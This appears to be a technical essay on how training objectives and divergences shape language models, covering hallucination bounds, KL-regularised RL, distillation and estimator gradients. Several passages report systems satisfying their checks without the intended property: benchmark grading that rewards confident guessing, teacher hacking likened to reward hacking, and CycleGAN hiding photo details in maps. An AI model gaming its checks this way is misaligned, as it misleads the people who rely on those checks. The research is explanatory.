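The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". It compares producing a valid answer with the easier task of recognising one. For each prompt c, let V_c be the set of valid answers and E_c the set of plausible errors. The recognition test presents a valid answer from the training distribution half the time and a random error the other half. The language model becomes a classifier with one rule, which is to accept an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where the minimum is over prompts. The theorem, which holds for any model and any training distribution without errors, is

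error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

where δ is the absolute difference between the model's total probability for the answers the classifier accepts and the training distribution's total for them.

The version without prompts has a short proof. Let A be the set of outputs the classifier accepts. Twice the misclassification rate equals the training distribution's probability outside A, where the classifier wrongly rejects valid outputs, plus the fraction of all errors that lie inside A. Each error inside A has a model probability above 1/|E|, so their total model probability is at least that fraction. Outside A, the model's total probability is at least the training distribution's minus δ. Valid outputs there contribute at most |V|/|E|, since each has a model probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest comes from errors. Adding the model's error probabilities inside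 and outside A gives the bound.

In a hypothetical training set, people always answer questions about birthdays correctly. The model has learned the date for 80% of the questions. For the other 20%, it has no information and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

- Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date for the unknown people. It is wrong only when the test presents the right date for one of them, which happens in half of 20% of cases, or 10%.
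- The classifier accepts only the known dates. The model and the training distribution both give these a total of 0.8, so δ is zero.
- The bound is 0.2 − 2/364, or 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

In this case the theorem is almost exact. It is useful in practice only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this after pretraining. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted answers by a common factor, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that factor, at a factor of one, has size δ. If δ were large, changing the factor slightly would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

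For arbitrary facts the paper again derives a bound from facts seen once. With N training examples and probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

share seen once − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. If 20% of the examples are facts seen once, the lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate is 18% with a hundred million examples, but only about 8% with one million. The paper also describes an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate exceeds the share seen once by at most 13/√N, so a calibrated model need not do much worse than the bound.

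### Tests, and a bound without calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts seen once in training and measured how often models generated false ones. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. These were trained on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the theory, because the theory's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

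Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. In one T5 run, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Two thirds of the way through training, they gave 5% of the examples ten times their usual weight. The model's miscalibration rose and stayed high, meaning that it matched its data less closely, but its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, as the theory allows. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slightly without the change.

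The remedy is less reliable than the relationship it is based on. In both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, the same late change made false statements more common. Adding extra weight early in training instead reduced them by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also start to bring up the favoured facts unprompted.

Even if miscalibration can reduce hallucination, a model can be relied on to avoid it entirely only if it never produces a statement outside its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026) show this in *Innovation*, working within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to unseen statements. Since the training data is all true, a model that makes false statements must innovate. Conversely, a model that innovates at all gives some probability to a falsehood with probability at least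 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest number of facts the source could contain and U is the set of unseen statements.

They prove two lower bounds on the rate of false statements, and neither assumes calibration:

- With probability at least 1 − ε, the rate is at least the innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|)).
- With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, it is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1.

With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, K/|U| is one in a million. If a model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements, the upper formula in the list guarantees, with 99% confidence, that at least 9.999% of its probability goes to false ones. The lower formula has an even smaller chance of failing, but it guarantees only that at least a ten-millionth of the model's probability goes to false statements.

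Kalai and Vempala's bound assumes that all unseen factoids have the same expected probability. Without this assumption, one of the subtracted terms grows with the number of training documents. In this example, the bound guarantees nothing after about ten thousand documents, leaving open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not need this assumption or depend on the amount of data, so they show that false statements persist as data grows. However, translating innovation back into missing facts divides the share of missing facts by K + 1. With a million facts, a 20% share becomes 0.00002%, so the bounds give almost no information about how common false statements are in a calibrated model.

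Innovation is also a very broad category, since a useful language model constantly writes new sentences. The theorem treats new statements as almost surely false because it assumes that the data offers no way to tell which unseen statements are true. But a model that has learned addition can give a correct sum it never saw. Das and Srivastava tested a setting that departs from their assumptions. They trained small word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and checked whether each generated text could be a review. The share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. However, the test measures coherence more than truth, and these models generalise far less well than modern ones.

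### Answering "I don't know"

Both papers on calibration reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, which the theorem permits because the system is badly calibrated. In the birthday example, suppose the model says "I don't know" for all the unknown people. The model then gives that answer a total probability of 0.2, while the training distribution gives it none. The classifier accepts the answer, so δ is 0.2 and the lower bound drops below zero.

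Pretraining penalises a model for saying it doesn't know. If a model guesses evenly among the dates for an unknown birthday, the forward KL is ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If it says "I don't know" 99% of the time and spreads the last 1% evenly over the dates, the forward KL is 10.5 nats. The model that always guesses therefore has the lower loss, even though it is wrong 99.7% of the time, compared with 1% for the model that usually says "I don't know".

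So the bounds apply to pretrained base models, and later training can avoid them by making the model less calibrated. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which both papers reprint, provide some evidence that this happens. They show that calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. However, those measurements come from multiple-choice questions, while the theorems concern calibration in free generation.

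Kalai and colleagues attribute the survival of hallucination through later training to the tests that developers try to do well on. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and zero for "I don't know". Under binary grading, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points on average. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so the same answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points.

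This explanation is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not test whether different grading would make models hallucinate less. To abstain usefully, a model must also be able to tell what it has learned from what it hasn't. This may be feasible, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activations carry information about whether an answer is accurate.

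If developers use binary grades as rewards, the reward-tilted target will contain the fault. Suppose the bridge model has transcripts as the reference, β = 1, and a reward of 1 for the right year and 0 for everything else. The target is then 0.80 for the right year, 0.15 for "I don't know" and 0.05 for a wrong year. The last two stay in their original ratio of three to one because they get the same reward.

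### Rewards whose best solution has little variety

The same property can make a model repetitive. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the tilted target by comparing pairs of answers. The normalising constant Z cancels in the comparison, which leaves

ln(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

When two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is. Equal rewards are normal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually scores 1.

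Suppose a problem has two correct answers, one common and one rare, which the reference model gives with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. It gives a wrong answer with the remaining probability of 0.90. Correct answers get reward 1 and the wrong answer gets 0. At β = 0.2, the tilt multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. After rescaling, the target probabilities are about 0.85 for the common correct answer, 0.09 for the rare one and 0.06 for the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the probability of the wrong answer falls almost to zero and those of the correct answers approach 0.90 and 0.10. Lowering β makes the model more accurate, but the common correct answer remains nine times as likely as the rare one. Better exploration during training would not change this ratio, because the optimum itself has it.

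When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can become a very large difference in probability under the target distribution. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the target makes the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. Noise alone could easily make a reward model's scores for two equally good poems differ by 0.1.

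When one answer has a higher reward but a lower reference probability than another, which of them is more likely depends on β. In one simulation, the first answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the second had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The simulated optimum did switch from the first answer to the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

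*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the target gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. This is correct but a very weak guarantee, since a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is also nonzero.

I would not be justified by the equal-reward result alone, however, to describe the objective as destroying variety.

The target has exactly as much variety among correct answers as the reference model had, so it looks repetitive only if the reference model already heavily favoured one of those answers.

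Experiments show a greater loss of variety than the target explains. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for each. Under ordinary KL-regularised training, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the runs. In most runs this was 1, which the original model already preferred. The target also makes 1 more likely than 2, so it cannot explain a run that ends on 2. Some of the variety must therefore disappear during training, on the way to the optimum.

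Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the training process. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that reverse KL causes it by reinforcing the first high-reward solution that training happens to find. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty can only oppose. These explanations can all be partly right, since the target may have little variety and training may reduce it further.

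### Changing the target to keep several answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that every good answer has the same probability at the optimum. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to each round of training:

1. From the answers the model has just written, select those whose reward reaches a threshold.
2. Among these, find the answer z that the reference model considers most likely.
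3. Replace the reward of each selected answer y with r(z) + β ln(π₀(z)/π₀(y)), and leave all other rewards alone.
4. Update the model as usual.

In the example with two correct answers, z is the common one and keeps its reward of 1. The rare one now receives 1 + 0.2 × ln 9, or 1.44. This exactly offsets the higher probability that the reference model gives the common answer, so the target becomes 0.48 for each correct answer and 0.03 for the wrong one. Ten samples would include the rare answer 63% of the time under the original target and almost always under the new one.

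With MARA, many runs of the task with 1 and 2 produced both numbers about equally often. The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and scored its answers to creative questions with a reward model not used in training. The score was 1.32 after GRPO, 1.45 after MARA with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 after MARA with a forward KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 after MARA with reverse KL and 4.62 after MARA with forward KL. However, a measure of variety in meaning did not improve, and the untrained model scored higher on it than any trained one. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but the range of molecular structures was not consistently wider.

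MARA gives equal probability to texts rather than to ideas, so if one proof can be written in 99 ways and another in only one, the target favours the first by 99 to 1. The method also raises the reward most for answers that are least likely under the reference model. This helps when the reward is right, but a strange answer that passes a faulty check gets the same boost. *SAGE* changes the reference model instead of the rewards, to favour neglected lines of reasoning where several seem plausible. It keeps the KL penalty because removing it can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward.

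Another approach is to replace the reverse KL in the penalty. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in at least one of several attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) argue that reverse KL speeds up this narrowing. Their method uses forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence and samples from the initial model, so the model keeps training on what it could already do. They report better results on mathematics and database queries for both single and repeated attempts, and less forgetting on other tasks.

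The new penalty cannot even out the target, because answers with equal rewards keep the reference model's proportions. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged. For a smooth f-divergence penalty, written as the reference model's average of f(π/π₀), this means that r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every answer, so answers with equal rewards have equal ratios π/π₀. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for forward KL, where the optimum is βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with the constant Λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In the example, a forward KL penalty with β = 0.2 gives 0.74, 0.08 and 0.18, again with nine common correct answers to each rare one. But forward KL does heavily penalise dropping an answer that the initial model used to give. Preserving variety in this way, without adding any, would explain the gains Li et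 al. report.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward r(y) of each outcome y by π(y), the probability that the current model gives it. Rare successes therefore count for more. The method has an effect only if each update treats the divisor π(y) as a fixed number, because otherwise the average of r(y)/π(y) under π is the sum of all rewards, which does not depend on the model. With the divisor fixed, the updates raise Σ r(y) ln π(y), which is the same as minimising forward KL to a target that gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

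That target gives each of the two correct answers a probability of one half and the wrong answer zero. A KL penalty with β = 0.2 pulls it slightly towards the reference model, to about 0.55 and 0.45 for the correct answers. The paper presents this as the penalty's proper role, since it no longer has to prevent collapse. But a target proportional to reward can give mediocre answers too much probability. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have a reward of 0.1 each, the hundred together receive 91% of the probability.

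| Objective in the example | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Forward KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| MARA with reverse KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
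| Inverse probability scaling, reverse KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | under 0.001 |

Whether an even split is better depends on the task. Someone who wants a sum checked needs only one correct answer, so a model that always gives the common one works well. A chemist looking for candidate drugs, or a mathematician whose usual method has failed, needs the rare answer too. The reward in the example is the same for all of them, so the developers have to decide how much variety they want and build it into the target.

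## Imperfect teachers and estimated divergences

Training a model to match a good stand-in for the true target, such as a capable teacher, usually moves the model closer to the target too. Training exploits the stand-in's flaws when the measured distance to the stand-in keeps falling but the distance to the target rises.

Suppose the transcripts' proportions are the true target for the bridge question, with 0.6 for the right year, 0.3 for "I don't know" and 0.1 for a wrong year. The teacher is overconfident and gives these answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15. The student starts by saying "I don't know" too often, and training moves its probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's.

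| Stage | Student | Forward KL, teacher to student | Forward KL, target to student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.300, 0.500, 0.200) | 0.483 | 0.193 |
| Halfway | (0.525, 0.300, 0.175) | 0.135 | 0.024 |
| Perfect match | (0.750, 0.100, 0.150) | 0 | 0.155 |

The teacher is closer to the target than the student was at the start, so distillation is worthwhile. But the student is much better halfway through training, when it says "I don't know" as often as people do. After that, it mostly learns the teacher's overconfidence, while the loss keeps falling steadily.

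Overfitting can do just as much harm, but it can be detected because it raises the loss on held-out text. A student that exploits its teacher's flaws moves closer to the teacher even on held-out prompts, so comparing the two models does not reveal the problem.

### Teacher hacking

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) formally define this failure in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. Let p_k be the student's distribution after k training steps, p_t the teacher's, and ρ the true target. Teacher hacking occurs, with respect to a chosen distance, if dist(p_k, p_t) decreases as k grows while dist(p_k, ρ) increases. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a learned reward.

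Nobody can compute a model's distance from human writing exactly, so the experiment uses a third model, the oracle, as the true target. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models with 77, 250 or 800 million parameters. The experiment had three steps:

1. The oracle answered real prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned both teacher and student on its answers. Neither model learned directly from the oracle after this.
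2. The student trained on the teacher's soft labels for a larger set of prompts: 200,000 for summarising news articles, 450,000 for translating English into German, and 500,000 for following instructions. Training lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the data.
3. On held-out prompts, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher, which any developer could do, and from the oracle, which is possible only in an experiment like this.

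In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher generated one summary per article, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on this fixed set. The student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. The two distances form a U-shaped curve when plotted against each other. The distance from the oracle also rose when the researchers used fixed data on the other two tasks, and when they trained with reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

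Some runs don't fit the definition of teacher hacking. When the same teacher trained the smallest student, the distance from the teacher also rose slightly, which is ordinary overfitting. When a 250-million-parameter teacher trained that student, the distance levelled off instead of falling. Tiapkin and colleagues still count this as teacher hacking.

The effect disappeared when the teacher or the student generated new answers for each batch. Replacing 10% of the fixed data with new student answers stopped the distance from the oracle from rising, and replacing half eliminated the effect. Training for only one to three epochs also avoided it.

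The variety of prompts also mattered. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of answers constant but used half the prompts with two answers each, or a fifth of the prompts with five answers each. On summarisation, the training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the distance from the oracle grew. Results for instruction following were similar. Translation showed almost no effect, perhaps because its short sentences already had little variety. When developers can't generate answers during training, the researchers recommend using more varied prompts or preparing several answers to each prompt in advance.

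These results complicate the explanation that the student exploits the teacher's flaws. In the summarisation runs, the KL from teacher to student stayed near 9 or above with fixed data, but fell to about 7 with new answers. The students that came closest to the imperfect teacher also came closest to the oracle. If closeness to a flawed teacher were harmful in itself, they should have ended up furthest from the oracle. Repeated training on the same answers seems to cause a large part of teacher hacking, so it is more like overfitting than its definition suggests.

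New data may not fully solve the problem, however. A KL of 7 is still far from a match, and a student that did match the teacher would reproduce all of the teacher's errors, whatever text it trained on. The experiment ended before this case was tested.

It did suggest a warning sign that requires no oracle. With new data, the distance from the teacher followed a polynomial law: each doubling of training time reduced it by about the same fraction, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. With fixed data, the curve bent away from that line around when the distance from the oracle began to rise. A developer could fit the line early in training and watch for the bend, but the paper does not measure how often this would give a false alarm.

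T5 models are encoder-decoders, which process the prompt with one part of the network and generate the answer with another. Most current chatbots use a single network for both and are far larger. The experiment therefore shows that teacher hacking can happen, but not how common or severe it is in today's models. Repeating it at a larger scale would require an oracle stronger than the teacher and enough computation to train for dozens of epochs.

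*Mismatch Matters* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that student-written text always protects against hacking. In on-policy distillation, the student can start repeating itself, and the teacher, given that text, predicts more repetition. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the measured KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63 without improving the student's reasoning.

### Discriminators as stand-ins

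A stand-in can also be a network that judges samples. In a generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a sample came from the real data. With p for the target and q for the generator's distribution, the discriminator is trained to maximise

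E_p[ln D] + E_q[ln(1 − D)]

The best possible discriminator has D = p/(p + q), and the expression then equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 ln 2. Training a generator to lower this value moves it towards the target and doesn't require knowing the target's probabilities.

Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behaviour in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The discriminator is trained to distinguish the learner's actions from an expert's, and reinforcement learning rewards the learner for actions that the discriminator cannot easily distinguish. Training alternates between the two networks. Unlike a fixed teacher, the discriminator can adapt when the learner exploits a weakness in it, but only if it has the capacity and information to distinguish the resulting actions from the expert's.

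An imperfect discriminator underestimates the divergence. Suppose the discriminator for the bridge question detects only whether an answer names a year. People name one 70% of the time. A model with probabilities (0.05, 0.30, 0.65) also names one 70% of the time, so this discriminator does no better than chance, and the measured divergence is zero. The true Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.25 nats, and the model gives a wrong year 65% of the time.

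CycleGAN, a 2017 system that translates between two kinds of image, is a well-known practical example. One of its networks turns aerial photographs into street maps, and another turns maps into photographs. Discriminators check that the outputs look like real maps and photographs. A further objective, cycle consistency, requires a photograph turned into a map and back to match the original. This is meant to make the map show the same place as the photograph.

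A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so the second network should have to invent details such as the texture of a roof. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the network reproduced many of the original details instead. In one example, a pattern of dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although the map showed the area as plain grey. The first network had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern that people could barely see, and the second had learned to decode it. The researchers could also make the second network produce an unrelated photograph of their choice by making tiny changes to a map.

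The system met both objectives, producing maps that looked realistic enough for the discriminator and reconstructions that closely matched the original photographs. The developers had wanted an accurate reconstruction to be evidence that the map visibly represented the place, but the hidden pattern let the system reconstruct the photograph whether or not it did.

### Several teachers and a shortened list

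Distillation can also fail when the teachers are good but the student's training uses only part of their output. *MOPD*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes multi-teacher on-policy distillation to combine skills. Developers train a separate teacher for each domain, then use all of them to train one student.

In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) used two teachers to train a student to decide when to call a tool, such as a flight search. One teacher specialised in tool calls and the other in direct answers, and each training example went to the appropriate teacher. All three models started from Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters.

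The student made the right choice between calling a tool and answering directly 88.6% of the time, up from 80.7% before training. It made 91.5% of the necessary calls, up from 68.5%, but it also called a tool in 14.2% of the cases that needed a direct answer, up from 7.2%. A model fine-tuned on both kinds of example, without distillation, made unnecessary calls in only 4.9% of those cases, although it made fewer of the necessary calls (75.5%).

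The average loss did not explain this drift, because the average divergence per token was about the same for the two teachers and the tool teacher's examples did not supply significantly more tokens. The first version of the paper, *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, attributed the drift to a few influential tokens, such as the marker that opens a tool call, which determines what kind of text follows. In support of this, the revised version reports that the 1% of tokens with the highest divergence accounted for 41% of the total divergence.

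The revised version also identifies a more specific cause. The student received only the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, to save computation and network traffic. Both distributions were rescaled to sum to one over this list before the divergence was computed. For direct answers, the list contained 99.99% of the teacher's probability, but it included the tool-call marker on only 0.4% of 500 prompts.

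Leaving out such an improbable token matters when the student gives it a much higher probability than the teacher does. Suppose the teacher almost never opens a tool call on a certain prompt, while the student does so 20% of the time and otherwise matches the teacher. If the token that opens the call is not on the list, rescaling the listed probabilities removes the difference, and the measured divergence is exactly zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence over the full vocabulary is about 0.075 nats.

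The tool teacher ranked the marker first on all 500 of its prompts, so the marker was always on its list. The tool teacher therefore pushed the student towards tool calls, while the other teacher usually gave no direct correction. Lengthening the list helped only slowly, and even a list of 256 tokens omitted the marker on 48% of the direct-answer prompts.

To test this explanation, Shen and colleagues added the marker to the direct-answer teacher's list, with the teacher's exact score for it. Adding it only at the first token of each answer cut the share of direct-answer cases that began with a tool call from 13.4% to 3.1%. But the share with a later call rose from 0.8% to 10.4%, so the total hardly changed. Adding the marker at every position reduced needless calls from 14.2% to 3.7%. Adding an unrelated token of similar probability reduced them only to 13.3%, so the length of the list was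 not the main cause.

This correction also reduced the share of necessary calls the student made from 91.5% to 79.1%, because the same parameters control its behaviour whether or not a call is needed. A more practical remedy is to combine the teacher's 32 most probable tokens with the student's. The combined list averaged 39 tokens and made each training step 16% slower. Needless calls fell to 7.4%, and the student still made 87.0% of necessary calls. In longer tasks, however, the share of dialogues completed without error fell from 7.0% to 4.1%.

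The omission also occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, where even a list of 256 tokens never included the token that opens a tool call. Combining the lists reduced needless calls from 28.8% to 11.1%. The researchers did not train a student on the teachers' full distributions, so they cannot say how much drift would remain without shortened lists.

Other proposals rebalance the teachers. For example, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) rescales each teacher's training signal according to how widely that signal varies. This can stop one teacher from dominating, but it does not add a correction that the signal lacks.

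### An accurate estimate with the wrong gradient

In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the penalty itself is an estimate from sampled answers. Three common estimators use a single answer y drawn from the model π. With r = π₀(y)/π(y), the reference model's probability divided by the model's, they are

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½ (ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the reverse KL. This is true of k1 by definition, and of k3 because r averages to one under the model, so the extra terms cancel. The value of k3 is also never negative, since ln r is at most r − 1. The average of k2 usually differs slightly from the reverse KL, but is close to it when the two models are similar.

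If the bridge model has probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and the transcripts' probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are the reference, the reverse KL is 0.092 nats, as before.

| Estimator | Value for the right year | Value for either other answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.288 | −0.693 | 0.092 | 0.392 |
| k2 | 0.041 | 0.240 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| k3 | 0.038 | 0.307 | 0.092 | 0.108 |

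For monitoring the KL, k3 is the best of the three here, since it has the correct average and much less noise than k1. But training uses the gradient of the KL, and an estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient. The average of an estimator k over the model's answers is Σ π(y) k(y), and differentiating it with respect to the model's parameters gives two terms:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln π]

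The first term reflects how the estimate for a given answer changes with the parameters, and the second reflects changes in how often the model gives each answer. If developers add k to the loss, standard software computes only the first term, because it does not differentiate through the sampling. If they subtract k from the reward, the software computes only the second.

For k1, the first term averages to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting k1 from the reward therefore gives the exact gradient, while adding it to the loss contributes only noise and no penalty on average. For k3, neither term is correct alone. Adding k3 to the loss gives the gradient of forward KL, while subtracting it from the reward gives the gradient of reverse KL minus the gradient of forward KL.

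*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) derives these results for k1 and k3 and tests what happens in training. It omits k2 because k2 is biased and less common. The table below shows how a unit-size step to reduce the penalty would change the bridge model's score for each answer before the softmax. The last column gives the paper's training results.

| Estimator and placement | Right year | "I don't know" | Wrong year | Result in training |
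|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (exact) | −0.157 | +0.118 | +0.039 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 in the reward | +0.032 | −0.024 | −0.008 | Not tested |
| k2 in the loss | −0.157 | +0.118 | +0.039 | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | +0.043 | −0.032 | −0.011 | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | −0.200 | +0.150 | +0.050 | Stable |

The model gives the right year more often than the reference does, so the penalty should lower that answer's score. With k3 in the reward, the penalty instead raises the score and pushes the model further from the reference, even though the average of k3 exactly equals the true divergence. In this example, the average of k2 is wrong, but using k2 in the loss gives the exact gradient.

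These calculations treat each answer as a single token. In longer answers, using k3 in the loss gives the forward KL at each token, but on text the model wrote itself. Tang and Munos warned about this mixture. If developers apply k2 to each token in the loss, the gradient leaves out how each token affects the text that follows.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every value. They suggest high bias and variance as the reason. Judging by the formula, another possible reason is that subtracting the forward KL gradient rewards the model for increasing its forward KL, which grows without limit as the model drops answers that the reference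 gives.

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. This was stable, but putting k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions than with k3 in the loss, in relative terms. In the same comparison, Llama's scores were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science.

The comparison may not isolate gradient quality, because the two methods have different targets. For single-token answers, k3 in the loss acts as a forward KL penalty. In the earlier example with two correct answers and β = 0.2, the target under that penalty gives the wrong answer a probability of 18%, compared with 6% under reverse KL. So the same β can constrain the model more in one method than in the other. Lower values of β improved both methods' scores, and in a separate test on code, training without a KL penalty worked best.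 Some of k1's advantage could therefore come from a weaker effective penalty.

Developers can get the exact gradient by using k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both of the gradient's terms. In a shorter experiment at β = 0.1, doing this with either estimator gave better results than using k3 in the loss alone.

None of this is exact if an earlier version of the model wrote the answers. Large training runs often work this way so that the hardware does not sit idle while the model generates text. In this setting, Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty. A KL penalty can therefore be useful even when its gradient is wrong, but the target in the formula may then differ from what the model learns.

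## When the model cannot match its target exactly

A model may be unable to reach its target even when the target is right and the gradient is correct. Go and colleagues point out that every divergence has the same minimum if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target exactly. If no setting does, each divergence can have its minimum at a different model. The choice of divergence also matters when training stops early, because different divergences take the model along different paths to the same end point.

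### One peak for two

Suppose drivers have to pass an obstacle in the middle of a road. Half pass on the left and half on the right. Their positions form two bell curves, centred 2 metres either side of the middle, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The obstacle fills the central metre of the road, so about 0.1% of drivers hit it. A model has to imitate the drivers with a single bell curve. Training can adjust the curve's centre and width.

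The curve with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target. Its centre is therefore in the middle of the road, its standard deviation is 2.06 metres, and the model hits the obstacle 19% of the time. The curve with the lowest reverse KL matches the positions of drivers on one side of the road almost exactly and gives the other side almost no probability.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hits the obstacle |
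|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve in the middle | 0.72 | 2.10 | 19% |
| Narrow curve on one side | 15.3 | 0.69 | 0.1% |

Forward KL averages over the drivers, so a model that almost never goes left gets a large penalty for every driver who does. Reverse KL averages over the model's own positions, so the side the model misses adds nothing. On the side the model covers, the narrow curve is about twice as high as the target, which adds about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

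These names describe what happens under certain conditions. Song and Zheng draw a similar picture with two Gaussians (bell curves) and state that the reverse-KL fit concentrates near one peak "for this separation". If the drivers pass only 1 metre either side of the middle, the target still has two clear peaks, but the best reverse-KL curve is centred between them. Its divergence is 0.23, compared with 0.63 for a curve that copies one peak. If the two peaks are equal, the best fit moves to one side only when they are more than about 5.6 standard deviations apart.

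Where training starts can also affect the result. With the original peaks, a curve centred on the obstacle with a standard deviation of 1.74 metres has a reverse KL of 1.87, and any small change to its centre or width raises it. Training that starts near this curve can get stuck there.

The most important condition is that the model cannot represent both peaks. If the model instead chose between the tokens "left" and "right", a softmax could give each a probability of one half, and both divergences would be zero.

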